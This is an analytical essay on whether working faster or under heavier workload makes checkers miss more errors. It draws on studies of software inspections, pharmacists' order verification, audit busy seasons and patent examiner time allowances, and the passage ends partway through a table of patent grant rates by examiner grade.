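Kelly, Sherif and Hops analysed 203 inspections at JPL between 1987 and 1990 in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*. In an average inspection, about five people covered 35 pages and found 4 major and 13 minor defects. Teams found fewer defects per page, especially minor ones, when they covered more pages. Meetings were limited to two hours, so covering more pages generally meant going faster.

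This is weak evidence about the speed of reading code, since only 34 of the inspections were of code. The rest covered requirements, designs and test plans. The curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted falls from about 1.7 defects per page for requirements to 0.3 for code. If code inspections also tended to cover more pages, the pooled figures would show fewer defects per page at higher speeds even if speed had no effect.

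A faster team can find fewer defects per page but more in total. In two hours, for example, a team that inspects 20 pages and finds 0.8 defects per page finds 16, while a team that inspects 40 pages and finds 0.5 per page finds 20. The faster team probably also misses more defects in the pages it inspects.

In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) checked NASA's guidelines against a much larger collection of records, from 81 projects at five NASA centres. The table shows the average number of defects found per inspection, with the number of inspections in brackets.

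| Guideline | Period | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per hour | Before 1995 | 15.6 (115) | 7.4 (355) |
| Pages per hour | 1995 and later | 4.4 (23) | 4.1 (134) |
| Meeting under two hours | Before 1995 | 8.5 (460) | 22.7 (29) |
| Meeting under two hours | 1995 and later | 3.7 (184) | 27.6 (7) |

Before 1995, inspections that followed the page-rate guideline found about twice as many defects as those that didn't, but there was no significant difference afterwards. Only 23 of the newer inspections followed the guideline, so Shull and Seaman could have missed a modest benefit. Their earlier analysis had found a benefit in the newer projects too, but it disappeared when they corrected data from some centres that had recorded the team's combined hours as the length of the meeting.

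In the two periods combined, inspections that followed the page-rate guideline found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. Inspections with long meetings found far more defects in each period, but it is unclear whether the extra time helped inspectors find defects or the defects made the meetings longer.

### How defects slow reviewers down

Suppose a team reads code at 300 lines an hour and spends another five minutes discussing and recording each defect it finds. The team inspects two 300-line units and finds half the defects in each. In the first unit it finds 3 defects, so the inspection takes 75 minutes, a rate of 240 lines an hour. In the second it finds 12, so the inspection takes two hours, a rate of 150 lines an hour. The slower inspection finds four times as many defects per line, even though the team reads both units at the same speed and finds the same share of the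 defects in each.

Difficult code takes reviewers longer to understand, and its author probably made more mistakes in it. Slow reviews can therefore find more defects per line even if the extra time only makes up for the difficulty.

Measuring the share of defects found, instead of the number per line, removes part of this problem, since reviewers no longer look better just because their program had more defects. But if reviewers spend longer on difficult code and still miss a larger share of its defects, the difficulty can hide a real benefit of slow reading.

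In one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who reviewed their own code at an average of over 700 lines an hour found 14 per cent of the defects. Peer inspections, at a little over 200 lines an hour, found 68 per cent. Speed alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because on the random-search curve, taking 3.5 times as long can raise detection at most 3.5 times, from 14 to 49 per cent. The colleagues' fresh view of the code may account for some of the rest.

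Most programmers now use lighter forms of review. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes how experts in these projects review small changes in their own area, each at a time that suits them. Paul and colleagues, in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), compared 516 reviews of this kind that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), longer reviews were more likely to have caught the defect, and reviews of changes spread over many directories were less likely to. Every review in the comparison had a defect to find, so the longer reviews didn't do better simply because their code contained one. But a reviewer who spots a security hole usually starts a discussion about it, which could make the review longer.

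### Programmers who reviewed their own code

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried more carefully to isolate the effect of review rate. They used records from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log the time they spend on each stage of a program and the defects they introduce and remove. Programmers review their own designs and code, much as an inspector studies a document alone before the meeting.

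Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of data, with 371 and 246 programs. Review rate was significantly related to the share of defects removed, even after they allowed for the developer's ability and other features of the process. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews.

Paulk's dissertation on similar data, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), shows how controls of this kind work. He measured ability by the number of defects per thousand lines found when testing a person's first three programs. His model of code reviews also included program size and the time spent writing each thousand lines. Writing time is useful because it may partly reflect how difficult the program was.

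Another of Paulk's models predicts the number of defects found in testing. In 1,758 C programs, each extra hour of code review per thousand lines was associated with about 1.5 fewer testing defects per thousand lines, with the other variables held constant. Slowing review from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, so the model predicts nearly 4 fewer defects per thousand lines, compared with an average of about 32.

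Defects tend to slow reviewers down, but this does not easily explain the result, because a program full of defects should also leave more for testing to find, which would make slow reviews look worse. However, the data seem to include programs that nobody reviewed, so part of the difference may come from reviewing at all rather than from reviewing slowly. Slow reviewers may also be more careful in ways that the measure of ability does not capture.

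These results are good evidence that rushing a review reduces detection, but weaker evidence for a limit of 200 lines an hour. The programs were training exercises, and each reviewer already knew the code from writing it. Reviewing someone else's code in a large system could easily take more time per line.

### Individual reading and the inspection meeting

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested whether larger teams or repeated inspections find more defects. Over 18 months, developers at Lucent Technologies carried out 88 inspections of a compiler they were building for telephone-switching software. For each inspection, the experimenters randomly chose the team size (one, two or four reviewers) and whether one team or two would inspect the code. They also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers,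 so that skilled people would not always end up in the same kind of team.

Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, and both did better than a single reviewer. Only seven inspections used one reviewer in one session, because the project dropped this arrangement as ineffective. But those seven came early in the project, when inspections generally found more defects, so the timing probably favoured the single reviewer. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or two reviewers into individuals, made no difference. Having the author repair the code before the second team saw it also made no difference.

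Reviewers found about 70 per cent of the defects while reading alone and the other 30 per cent at the meeting. Porter and colleagues cite earlier estimates that put the meeting's share at about 25 per cent, or only 5 per cent for design inspections. Reviewers therefore seem to find most defects before the meeting. NASA's page rate counts only meeting hours, so a team could follow it with almost no preparation. Developers at Lucent generally limited preparation to 300 lines over at most two hours.

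It is less clear why four reviewers did no better than two. Reviewers in teams of four each found about as many defects as those in teams of two, and teammates seldom found the same ones, so the larger teams should have found more in total. However, the larger teams discarded a greater share of the reported issues at the meeting, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the discarded issues were real defects.

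The experiment may also have been too insensitive to show the difference. The experimenters planned it using simulations that assumed 16 to 32 defects in a typical 300-line unit, but the median inspection found only 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four in a unit of that size. The experimenters did not know how many defects the units actually contained. They tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but the lists often had no defect in common.

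Only 13 per cent of the issues reviewers noted while reading alone were defects that would affect how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance. At 18 seconds per line, a reviewer who spends half the time thinking about style has nine seconds left to look for defects. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving more of the style checks to automated tools, and expect larger gains from better ways of reading code than from reorganising the team.

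Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, compared two ways of inspecting code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Some inspectors used an ordinary checklist. Others read the code from a particular point of view, such as a tester's, and had to produce something from it, such as test cases. Pairs using the second method found more of the defects and spent less time per defect. Writing test cases forces a reader to work out what the code does, which reading more slowly does not.

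### Testing pace with known defects

An experiment could test the effect of pace directly by using code with known defects. Experimenters could restore real bugs that had been fixed in old programs, which would probably be more realistic than invented ones. Each reviewer would read several programs alone, at 100, 200, 400 and 800 lines an hour. Rotating the programs so that different reviewers read each one at each speed would keep difficult code from always getting the most time. The clock would stop while a reviewer wrote down a defect.

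If reviewers found the same share of the defects at 200 and 400 lines an hour, the relationship between speed and defects found in companies' records would probably come from defects and difficult code slowing people down. If the share fell, the results at other speeds would help show whether reviewers were short of time or close to their detection ceiling. Suppose they find half of the defects at 200 lines an hour. With a ceiling of 1, the random-search curve predicts they would find 75 per cent at 100 lines an hour, so halving the pace is worth considering. With a ceiling of 0.55, they could gain at most 5 percentage points, and the company would do better to train its reviewers or change how they read.

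## Pharmacists' verification workload and dispensing errors

Pharmacists check much shorter items than code reviewers do, and far more of them. They make two checks. The first is order verification, or the clinical check, in which a pharmacist decides whether a doctor's order suits the patient. She compares the dose, route, frequency and duration with the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*. The second is the final accuracy check, in which a pharmacist compares the package with the prescription after someone has taken the drug from the shelf and labelled it.

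Order verification can catch an overdose, an allergy, a drug interaction, or a second order for something the patient has already had. The final accuracy check can catch a wrong drug, strength, form or quantity, or a label with the wrong directions. James, Barlow and colleagues (2009) reviewed 60 papers in *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* and found that those were the most common dispensing errors. But a package that matches a faulty prescription will pass the accuracy check, and a sensible order entered for the wrong patient can pass both checks.

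Pharmacists also miss some errors because they lack the information needed to detect them. The American Public Health Association's policy statement *Improving Public Health by Advancing a Multicomponent Approach* (2024) points out that pharmacies without access to health records can't detect that a drug is dangerous for someone with a particular disease. This lowers the highest detection rate a pharmacist can reach, *a*, and extra time won't raise it unless the pharmacist uses that time to phone the doctor.

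### Errors per shift and errors per order

The best-known study of verification workload, Gorbach's (2013) *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, counted the errors that staff at a large Houston hospital reported between July 2011 and June 2012. In that year, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Thirty-one of the pharmacists made at least one of these errors, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*.

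The error rate rose significantly with the number of orders each pharmacist verified. Pharmacy Times gives the rates per 100 shifts.

| Orders verified per pharmacist per shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 |

At first sight, these rates contradict the overall rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders. If a "shift" meant one pharmacist's shift, 100 shifts in the lowest band would include at most 20,000 orders, at 200 or fewer per shift, so that band would have at least 12.9 errors per 100,000 orders. The middle band would have at least 21, and the top band would also be above 4.87 unless its pharmacists each verified more than 2,000 orders per shift. The overall rate is an average of the three bands, so it can't be lower than all of them.

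A "shift" here probably means a shift for the whole pharmacy. With three shifts a day, the 366 days of the study had 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors in 1,098 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which fits the table. Several pharmacists would then have shared about 1,700 orders in an average shift.

A rise in errors per shift doesn't show that pharmacists checked less well when they were busy, because a shift with three times as many orders would have three times as many errors even if the risk per order stayed the same. Reported errors per shift rise 4.3-fold from the lowest workload band to the highest. If the typical loads in those bands were 150 and 450 orders and the number of pharmacists was the same, volume would account for a threefold rise, and the risk per order would have gone up by about 44 per cent. But from the middle band to the highest, errors rise by about a third while orders rise by half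 (taking 300 as the middle load), so the risk per order would have fallen slightly.

Even the 44 per cent figure assumes that every shift had the same number of pharmacists. If the quiet shifts had three pharmacists and the busiest had eight, the rate would fall from 5.7 errors per 100,000 orders on the quiet shifts to 3.1 on the busiest. Staffing did vary, and Gorbach found that the number of pharmacists per shift was significantly related to the error rate. The published figures therefore can't show whether the risk per order rises with workload.

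The lowest band's rate also rests on very few errors. If there were 1,098 shifts and every one fell into one of the three bands, only two sets of whole numbers reproduce all three rates, one with four errors in the lowest band and the other with six. Four more reported errors in that band would have raised its rate by at least two-thirds.

Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the process was "remarkably safe overall". The published rates by severity correspond to 19 near misses, 71 errors that reached a patient and 2 that caused harm. Whether the process is safe depends on how many errors went unreported.

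### Errors that nobody reports

*Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* cites hospital studies that found between 8.8 and 14.7 prescribing errors per 100 orders. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)* reports that 52 pharmacists at a hospital in Jeddah made 14,144 interventions on about 155,649 orders in three months, or 9.1 per 100, which excludes any errors they missed.

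If 9 per cent of the Houston orders contained an error, about 170,000 errors entered the check. If the 92 reports were the only misses, the pharmacists missed about 0.05 per cent of errors. If they missed 20 per cent, as inspectors commonly do, about 34,000 errors got through and staff reported about one in 370 of them. Many prescribing errors are minor, which makes it more plausible that thousands passed without a report. In *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors*, about half of the 7,187 errors that pharmacists intercepted in six weeks had little potential for harm. The true miss rate in Houston is probably between 0.05 and 20 per cent, a range too wide to be useful for setting a workload.

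Researchers who look for dispensing errors themselves find many more than incident reports record. James and colleagues describe a comparison at a mail-order pharmacy, where observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions and incident reports recorded none. In *Medication Dispensing Errors in Community Pharmacies*, investigators inspected 5,784 prescriptions in the United States and found errors in 1.57 per cent. They also recorded 74 near errors, which the Center for Health Design defines as errors that staff found and corrected before handing over the medicine.

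Staff corrected 74 errors and left 91 uncorrected, which gives a rough detection probability of 45 per cent. James and colleagues cite an estimate that pharmacists in England and Wales catch 85 per cent of dispensing errors. But that estimate assumes only 134,341 errors a year in community pharmacies, in countries whose pharmacies and hospitals together dispense about 900 million medicines. At the American error rate there would be millions of errors. The 85 per cent is probably a share of the errors that somebody noticed, which would include all the errors pharmacists caught but not all the ones they missed. The 45 per cent could be too low, since staff may have corrected some errors before an observer saw them.

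Dispensing error rates differ so much between studies that the differences could easily hide an effect of workload. A report published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) cites four well-designed studies of community pharmacies that found rates from 1.7 to 24 per cent, despite using similar definitions and methods.

California pharmacies must report prescription errors to the state within 14 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mandatory Staffing Regulations Restructure Retail Immunizations*. This should help with errors that staff know about and would rather not report, but not with errors that no one discovers. Planting errors in medicines and counting how many the checkers miss would give a proper miss rate. James and colleagues describe simulations that do this, but only two of the 60 papers they reviewed used the method. The planted errors may also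 differ from real ones, and a quiet test room lacks the phone calls and queues of a working pharmacy.

### Workload in community pharmacies

Malone and colleagues (2007) combined a survey of community pharmacies with pharmacy claims, which show when a pharmacy dispensed two interacting drugs even if nobody noticed or volunteered a report (PSNet, *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, 2010). The pharmacies filled an average of 14.1 prescriptions per pharmacist-hour, which allows a little over four minutes of pharmacist time for each. Each extra prescription per hour was associated with a 3 per cent higher risk of dispensing a potentially harmful interaction. Ten more per hour would mean a risk about 34 per cent higher (1.03¹⁰ = 1.34) if the relation held that far.

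This is better evidence than the Houston reports, but it compares different pharmacies. A busy pharmacy may serve more patients who take several drugs, so more interactions reach the check. Claims also leave out the interactions that pharmacists stopped, so they can't give a miss rate. PSNet adds that staffing and automation also predicted interactions, and that the study did not measure harm to patients.

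Interruptions add to pharmacists' workload even when the number of prescriptions stays the same. In a 1999 study by Flynn and colleagues, summarised by the Center for Health Design, the error rate was 6.55 per cent for sets of prescriptions with a distraction and 5.64 per cent for sets without one. The effect appeared over half-hour periods but not in individual prescriptions. Perhaps pharmacists recheck a prescription after an interruption, which prevents errors in that prescription but leaves less time for the next ones.

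Grasha and Schell (2001), in *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task*, assigned people either 70 or 80 minutes to fill 42 simulated orders. The slower pace predicted data-entry errors. This is weak evidence that pharmacists can hurry safely, because the two paces differ by only 14 seconds per order and the task was filling orders rather than checking them.

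### Two hospitals in Taiwan

Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, followed two large medical centres in Taiwan month by month from 2012 to 2018. Pharmacists in Taiwan do all the dispensing, without technicians. At the two centres, about 394 pharmacists handled some 464,000 prescriptions a month, an average of 52 per pharmacist per working day. For every 10,000 prescriptions, they made about 30 suggestions to the prescribing doctors and recorded about 8 dispensing errors.

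Each extra prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with about 2 per cent fewer suggestions from pharmacists. If doctors made mistakes at a constant rate, this means that pharmacists were finding fewer mistakes. Pharmacists had a reason to record their suggestions, since the hospitals paid up to 100 Taiwan dollars (about US$3.30) for each. When they were busy, they made fewer suggestions even about problems that the software had flagged.

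A 2 per cent fall in detection is about as steep as the random-search curve allows. A 53rd prescription cuts the time for each by 1.9 per cent, and on that curve detection can't fall by a larger proportion than time does. But review time may shrink faster than this, because pharmacists may fill the prescriptions first and review them in whatever time is left. If filling takes 7 minutes per prescription in a 480-minute day, going from 52 to 53 prescriptions cuts the review time for each from 2.23 to 2.06 minutes, or nearly 8 per cent. Shao and colleagues also suspect that busy pharmacists protect the accuracy of dispensing at the expense of review.

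The figures for dispensing errors are harder to believe. Over the whole period, each extra prescription per day was associated with 4 per cent fewer recorded errors. Shao and colleagues call this result "deceptive" and think busy pharmacists failed to report errors. From 2016 to 2018, when better software had probably made reporting easier, each extra prescription was associated with about 1 per cent more recorded errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the later result was only just significant. The two hospitals had almost the same workload and the same reporting system, yet one recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other recorded 1, so something other than workload had a much larger effect on the records.

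### Errors that take up pharmacists' time

*Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision* (2026) shows why records of time and errors can mislead in pharmacy, as they do in code inspection. Students listed the medicines that newly admitted patients were taking, and a pharmacist corrected the lists. Pharmacists who spent longer corrected more errors (a correlation of 0.45). But when other students had supervised the work, the pharmacist found 0.9 errors per list instead of 1.5 and took 11 minutes instead of 23. At least part of the correlation must therefore exist because errors take time to fix.

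### Timed dispensing

Employers usually time how long a prescription takes to fill, not how long the pharmacist takes to check it. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that runs its own pharmacies, aimed to fill 80 per cent of new prescriptions within 15 minutes, according to Drug Topics' *R.Ph.s chafe under systems that time their dispensing*. Steven Gray, a Kaiser manager, said the target came from surveys in which patients who waited less were more satisfied. When a pharmacy fell behind, Kaiser sent a team to find out why, and sometimes hired more staff. It also sent most refills to robotic centres.

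One Kaiser pharmacist praised the organisation and said the work was nothing like an assembly line, but also said managers judged pharmacists on their speed every day. Another chain used a red light on the computer screen to warn pharmacists who were falling behind. Charles Duhon, a pharmacist in Oklahoma, said the pressure made him feel like "the guy behind the hotdog stand".

A waiting-time target, unlike a conveyor, leaves less time for each check as the queue grows. On a quiet morning a pharmacist can study a difficult prescription for several minutes. If eight filled prescriptions reach her together with five minutes left, she has less than 40 seconds for each, unless she lets some run late. An average of prescriptions per hour does not show these rushes, which may be when she misses the most errors. Gray's defence of the target also concerns waiting time, which patients can easily judge,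 whereas they seldom know whether the pharmacist checked the medicine properly.

Managers can care as much about prescription volume as about waiting time. In *Beyond Prescription Volume*, Mostafavi (2026) recalls that at the chain pharmacy he managed, the number of prescriptions sold could determine the store's tier and therefore his chance of a bonus. He accepts that pharmacies have to be efficient, but objects that volume displaces the rest of a pharmacist's work.

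Pharmacists' other work also takes time from checking. During the 2022 vaccination campaign, a Walgreens store near Chicago scheduled injections every 15 minutes from 9.30 a.m. to 6.15 p.m., an employee told The New Republic (*The New Omicron Booster and Flu Season Have Pushed Pharmacy Workers*). APHA reports that in a national survey that year, 82 per cent of pharmacists thought their growing list of activities was making patients less safe.

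In many other surveys and interviews, including those in a 2026 review, *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies*, pharmacists blame workload for errors. They know the work best, but citing workload also takes blame away from whoever made the mistake. Their accounts are good evidence that they feel rushed but don't reliably show how many errors rushing causes.

### Limits on prescriptions per pharmacist

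Fred Mayer, president of a pharmacists' consumer advocacy group, told Drug Topics that a pharmacist should fill no more than 180 prescriptions per shift. That is 22.5 an hour over an eight-hour shift, well above the average in Malone's survey. Mondaq's *Nevada’s Proposed Pharmacy Staffing Rules Raise A Broader Question* describes a proposed rule for pharmacies that expect to fill more than 250 prescriptions in a day. They would generally need two pharmacists for at least three-quarters of their opening hours between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. One pharmacist filling 250 prescriptions over those twelve hours would have just under three minutes for each. Shao and colleagues cite far lower daily limits per pharmacist of 40 prescriptions in Japan and, in Taiwan's medical centres, 40 for inpatients or 70 for outpatients.

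Part of the gap exists because the jobs differ, since an American pharmacist has technicians to count and label. But the workload studies don't support any of these numbers, and the Houston researchers called for further work to find a safe maximum per hour.

Nevada's retailers object that the rule could close stores and make patients wait for urgent medicines. In KTNV's *Retailers say new pharmacy regulation could hurt patients*, Bryan Wachter, president of their association, says he would prefer to let technicians approve established medicines, so that pharmacists needn't check each one. That would leave pharmacists more time for new prescriptions, but it would also remove their check on repeats, and a drug that was safe last year may no longer suit a patient whose kidneys have since got worse.

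Mondaq makes a stronger objection, that 275 routine prescriptions in an automated pharmacy may be less work than 200 that need compounding or counselling. A limit could allow for this by counting a difficult order as more than one. Dakwa, Marshall and Chaffee recorded pharmacists' screens to test whether pharmacists spend longer verifying complex orders, and times like these could be used to decide how much each order counts. But pharmacists in a hurry may already spend too little time on complex orders, so weights based on those times could be too low.

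## Time pressure in auditing and patent examination

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain significant errors, and a patent examiner checks whether an invention deserves a patent. A single case can take days or weeks. The 1,016 South Korean audits analysed in *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality* (Heo, Kwon and Tan, 2021) took a team 1,491 hours on average. American patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an application (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*).

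Auditors and patent examiners also choose which evidence to look at. A chip inspector has the whole chip in front of her, but an auditor can test only a sample of a company's invoices. The problem with a patent application is often that an older document already describes the invention, and the examiner has to find that document. Neither task has a natural end, so time pressure affects both how much evidence they gather and how carefully they read it.

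In auditing and patent examination, nobody knows how many errors there were to find. An error in audited accounts becomes known only if somebody later corrects it, and an invalid patent may never be challenged. Planting errors in a real company's accounts is hardly practical, so researchers rely on indirect measures of how good the checking was.

### The busy season and abnormal accruals

More than 65 per cent of listed American companies, and more than 90 per cent of Korean ones, end their financial year in December. Their auditors therefore have a busy season from January to March. Workload compression is the degree to which an auditor's clients share the same year-end. One measure is the share of a local office's audit fees that comes from clients with the same year-end. An office that earns $8 million of its $10 million in audit fees from companies with a December year-end has a compression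 of 0.8 for that month.

López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, studied 8,384 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2006 to 2009. Companies with a December year-end had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain earnings benchmarks. Both differences were greater when the auditor's workload was more compressed.

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that does not match cash received or paid. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but its operations brought in only $7 million in cash. The other $3 million are accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. If comparable companies would have accruals of $2 million, the remaining $1 million is abnormal. Managers can raise reported profit by making optimistic estimates, for example of how many customers will pay, and a careful auditor may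 make them change those estimates. Large abnormal accruals could therefore mean the auditor was not careful enough.

But accruals can also be unusual because the business is unusual, and an optimistic estimate may be within the accounting rules, so the auditor hasn't missed an error. Some companies also beat a benchmark because they had a good year. Both proxies describe the accounts after the audit, so, like an escape rate, they depend on how many errors the accounts contained beforehand. If companies with a December year-end have more optimistic managers, their accounts will look worse even if their auditors are just as thorough.

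### What auditors say about their hours

Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 776 current and former auditors in late 2013. The auditors had worked an average of 65 hours a week in their last busy season and 80 in the busiest weeks. On average, they thought quality begins to fall above 60 hours a week, though 29 per cent thought their hours made no difference to quality.

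The survey collected opinions and did not count missed errors. Only 22 per cent of recipients completed it, and 87 per cent of the auditors worked or had worked for the Big 4, the largest accounting firms.

Long hours also differ from too little time per item. An auditor with three clients can give each 20 hours in a 60-hour week but only about 13 in a 40-hour week. Overtime makes her more tired but gives her more time for each client. Shorter weeks would therefore help only if her firm also gave her less work or more colleagues.

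The auditors' examples show how a rushed checker can change the evidence. One junior auditor had trouble getting documents for a sample of transactions, so the team drew a new sample, hoping its paperwork would arrive faster. This makes the audit less likely to find errors, because missing paperwork can be a sign of a problem. A more senior auditor said that late in an audit, people stopped asking "does this work" and started asking "how can I document that this works". In signal detection terms, they had raised their criterion for reporting a problem.

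### Audit hours by rank

Since 2014, Korean auditors have had to publish the hours that each rank of staff worked and the dates of their fieldwork, the period after the year-end when they collect evidence from the client. Heo and colleagues counted an accounting firm as busy on any day when more than a fifth of its clients had fieldwork under way. They classed an audit as a busy-season audit if at least 70 per cent of its fieldwork fell on such days.

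| Average per audit | Busy season (671 audits) | Other times (345 audits) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of fieldwork | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| All hours after the year-end | 484 | 510 |
| Senior auditors' hours | 305 | 329 |
| Junior auditors' hours | 114 | 111 |
| Engagement partners' hours | 35 | 39 |
| Accounts with a misstatement | 14.8% | 10.1% |

A misstatement here means an error in the accounts that the company later corrected. This is a better proxy than abnormal accruals because it records an actual mistake, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered.

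Misstatements were 47 per cent more common after busy-season audits, but the auditors had worked only 5 per cent fewer hours after the year-end. On the random-search curve, a checker who misses 10 per cent of errors would miss 11.2 per cent with 5 per cent less time, so the lost hours are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Tiredness may explain more of it. Heo and colleagues estimate that senior auditors worked 12.4 hours a day during busy-season fieldwork, and the same calculation gives about 11.5 hours at other times. The busy-season clients may also have had more errors to begin with, although they were similar in size, debt and profitability.

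The extra errors may also have been small. About a third of the misstatements were immaterial, or too small to matter to users of the accounts. When Heo and colleagues counted only material errors, they found no reliable difference between busy-season audits and others. Auditors under pressure may let small errors through but still catch the serious ones. It is also possible that the sample was too small to reveal a difference, since only 91 companies had material errors.

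Accounting firms mainly cut back on senior auditors, who have at least three years' experience and do much of the fieldwork. Abnormal accruals rose less in busy-season audits where senior and junior auditors did a larger share of the work, but misstatements did not show this pattern. More partner time did not seem to help. Partners mostly review what others collect, so they can't easily spot a problem if nobody gathered the evidence for it. Review partners also told Heo and colleagues that they spend longer on audits with complicated problems, which could hide any benefit of their time. Defects slow down code reviewers in a similar way.

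Auditors can do some of their testing before the year ends, which they call interim work. It accounted for two-thirds of the hours in these audits. Firms did not do more of it for busy-season clients overall, but abnormal accruals and misstatements rose less in the busy-season audits that included more of it. This makes sense if auditors have more time to spare in October than in February. However, a company with orderly records may be easier to audit early and also have fewer errors, so interim work may not explain the whole difference. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, has questioned how well auditors carry the results of early tests forward to the year-end.

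### Companies that changed their year-end

In *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality*, Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley (2019) examined companies that moved their year-end into or out of the auditor's busy period. They found no difference in audit quality after the change. Companies that moved to a quieter period paid lower fees, and their auditors needed less effort.

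This comparison has an advantage over the work of López and Peters, because differences between companies in their business or managers probably exist both before and after the move and so are unlikely to distort the result. The experiment in which each chip inspector worked at five speeds has the same advantage. But a company seldom changes its year-end without a reason, such as a merger, and that reason may itself affect the accounts. The result is good evidence against a large effect of the busy season, but the proxies are noisy enough that a modest one could go unnoticed.

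### Large and small accounting firms

*Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* measures the workload of individual offices of American accounting firms by dividing the total assets of each office's December clients by its number of staff. Its proxies for poor auditing are restatements, in which a company reissues its accounts, and weaknesses in a company's financial controls that the auditor failed to report.

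Among larger listed companies, which have to file their accounts sooner, a heavier workload for auditors was associated with more misstatements only in companies audited by smaller accounting firms. These firms may find it harder to move staff to an office that needs them. At the Big 4, a heavier workload was associated with worse audits of smaller companies, which file later, perhaps because staff are worn out from the earlier audits.

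The effect at the smaller firms was slight. When workload rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a misstatement rose by 2.5 per cent, which would raise a misstatement rate of 10 per cent to about 10.2 per cent. But assets per employee is a crude measure of workload, since a bank with a hundred times the assets of a factory doesn't need a hundred times as many audit hours. Such measurement error could make the effect of workload look smaller than it is.

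The same paper cites Chang and colleagues (2017), who found that the PCAOB was more likely to report a deficiency when it inspected accounting firms with heavier workloads. Inspections test the auditor's work more directly, because the inspectors look at what the auditor did. They still don't give a miss rate, since an auditor can skip a necessary test on accounts that happen to be correct.

### Filing deadlines and busy partners

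An early filing deadline shortens the time for an audit in any season. Lambert and colleagues (2017) measured this pressure by the number of days between the year-end and the audit report, and according to Heo and colleagues they also found that pressure was associated with lower quality. But an auditor can finish in few days because she has a large team or a simple client, or take many days because she is working on five audits at once. Calendar days are therefore a poor measure of the time per item, t.

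Other researchers count how many clients each partner has. Patrício (2025) studied 185 listed German companies in a master's thesis, *The effects of audit partners' busyness on audit report lag*, and found that partners with more listed clients signed their reports later and that their clients had larger abnormal accruals. The number of listed clients had no consistent link with real earnings management, in which managers change what the company does, for example by cutting research, to raise its reported profit.

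Patrício lists four earlier studies that found lower audit quality among busy partners and two that did not. In one of those two, Goodwin and Wu (2016) argue that partners take on only as many clients as they can handle. A capable partner might manage eight clients as well as a weaker one manages four, so comparing partners can hide the loss of quality from an extra client, just as comparing inspectors can hide the loss of accuracy from working faster.

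### Patent examiners before and after promotion

The American patent office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, so an examiner at grade 14 has about half as long as one at grade 7. The office enforces these allowances through a quota that it checks every two weeks, so examiners can spend longer on one application if they make up the time on another.

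A patent examiner has to grant an application unless she can give a reason for refusing it. The applicant does not have to prove that the invention deserves a patent. The examiner may find one earlier document that covers the whole invention, which shows that it is not new. Otherwise she may have to combine several documents to show that it would have been obvious to someone in the field, which takes longer. If she runs out of time before she finds a reason, the application passes, just as an item passes when an inspector finds no defect.

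Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using data on about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications decided by July 2012. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points higher an examiner's grant rate was than at grade 7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after adjusting for experience |
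|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

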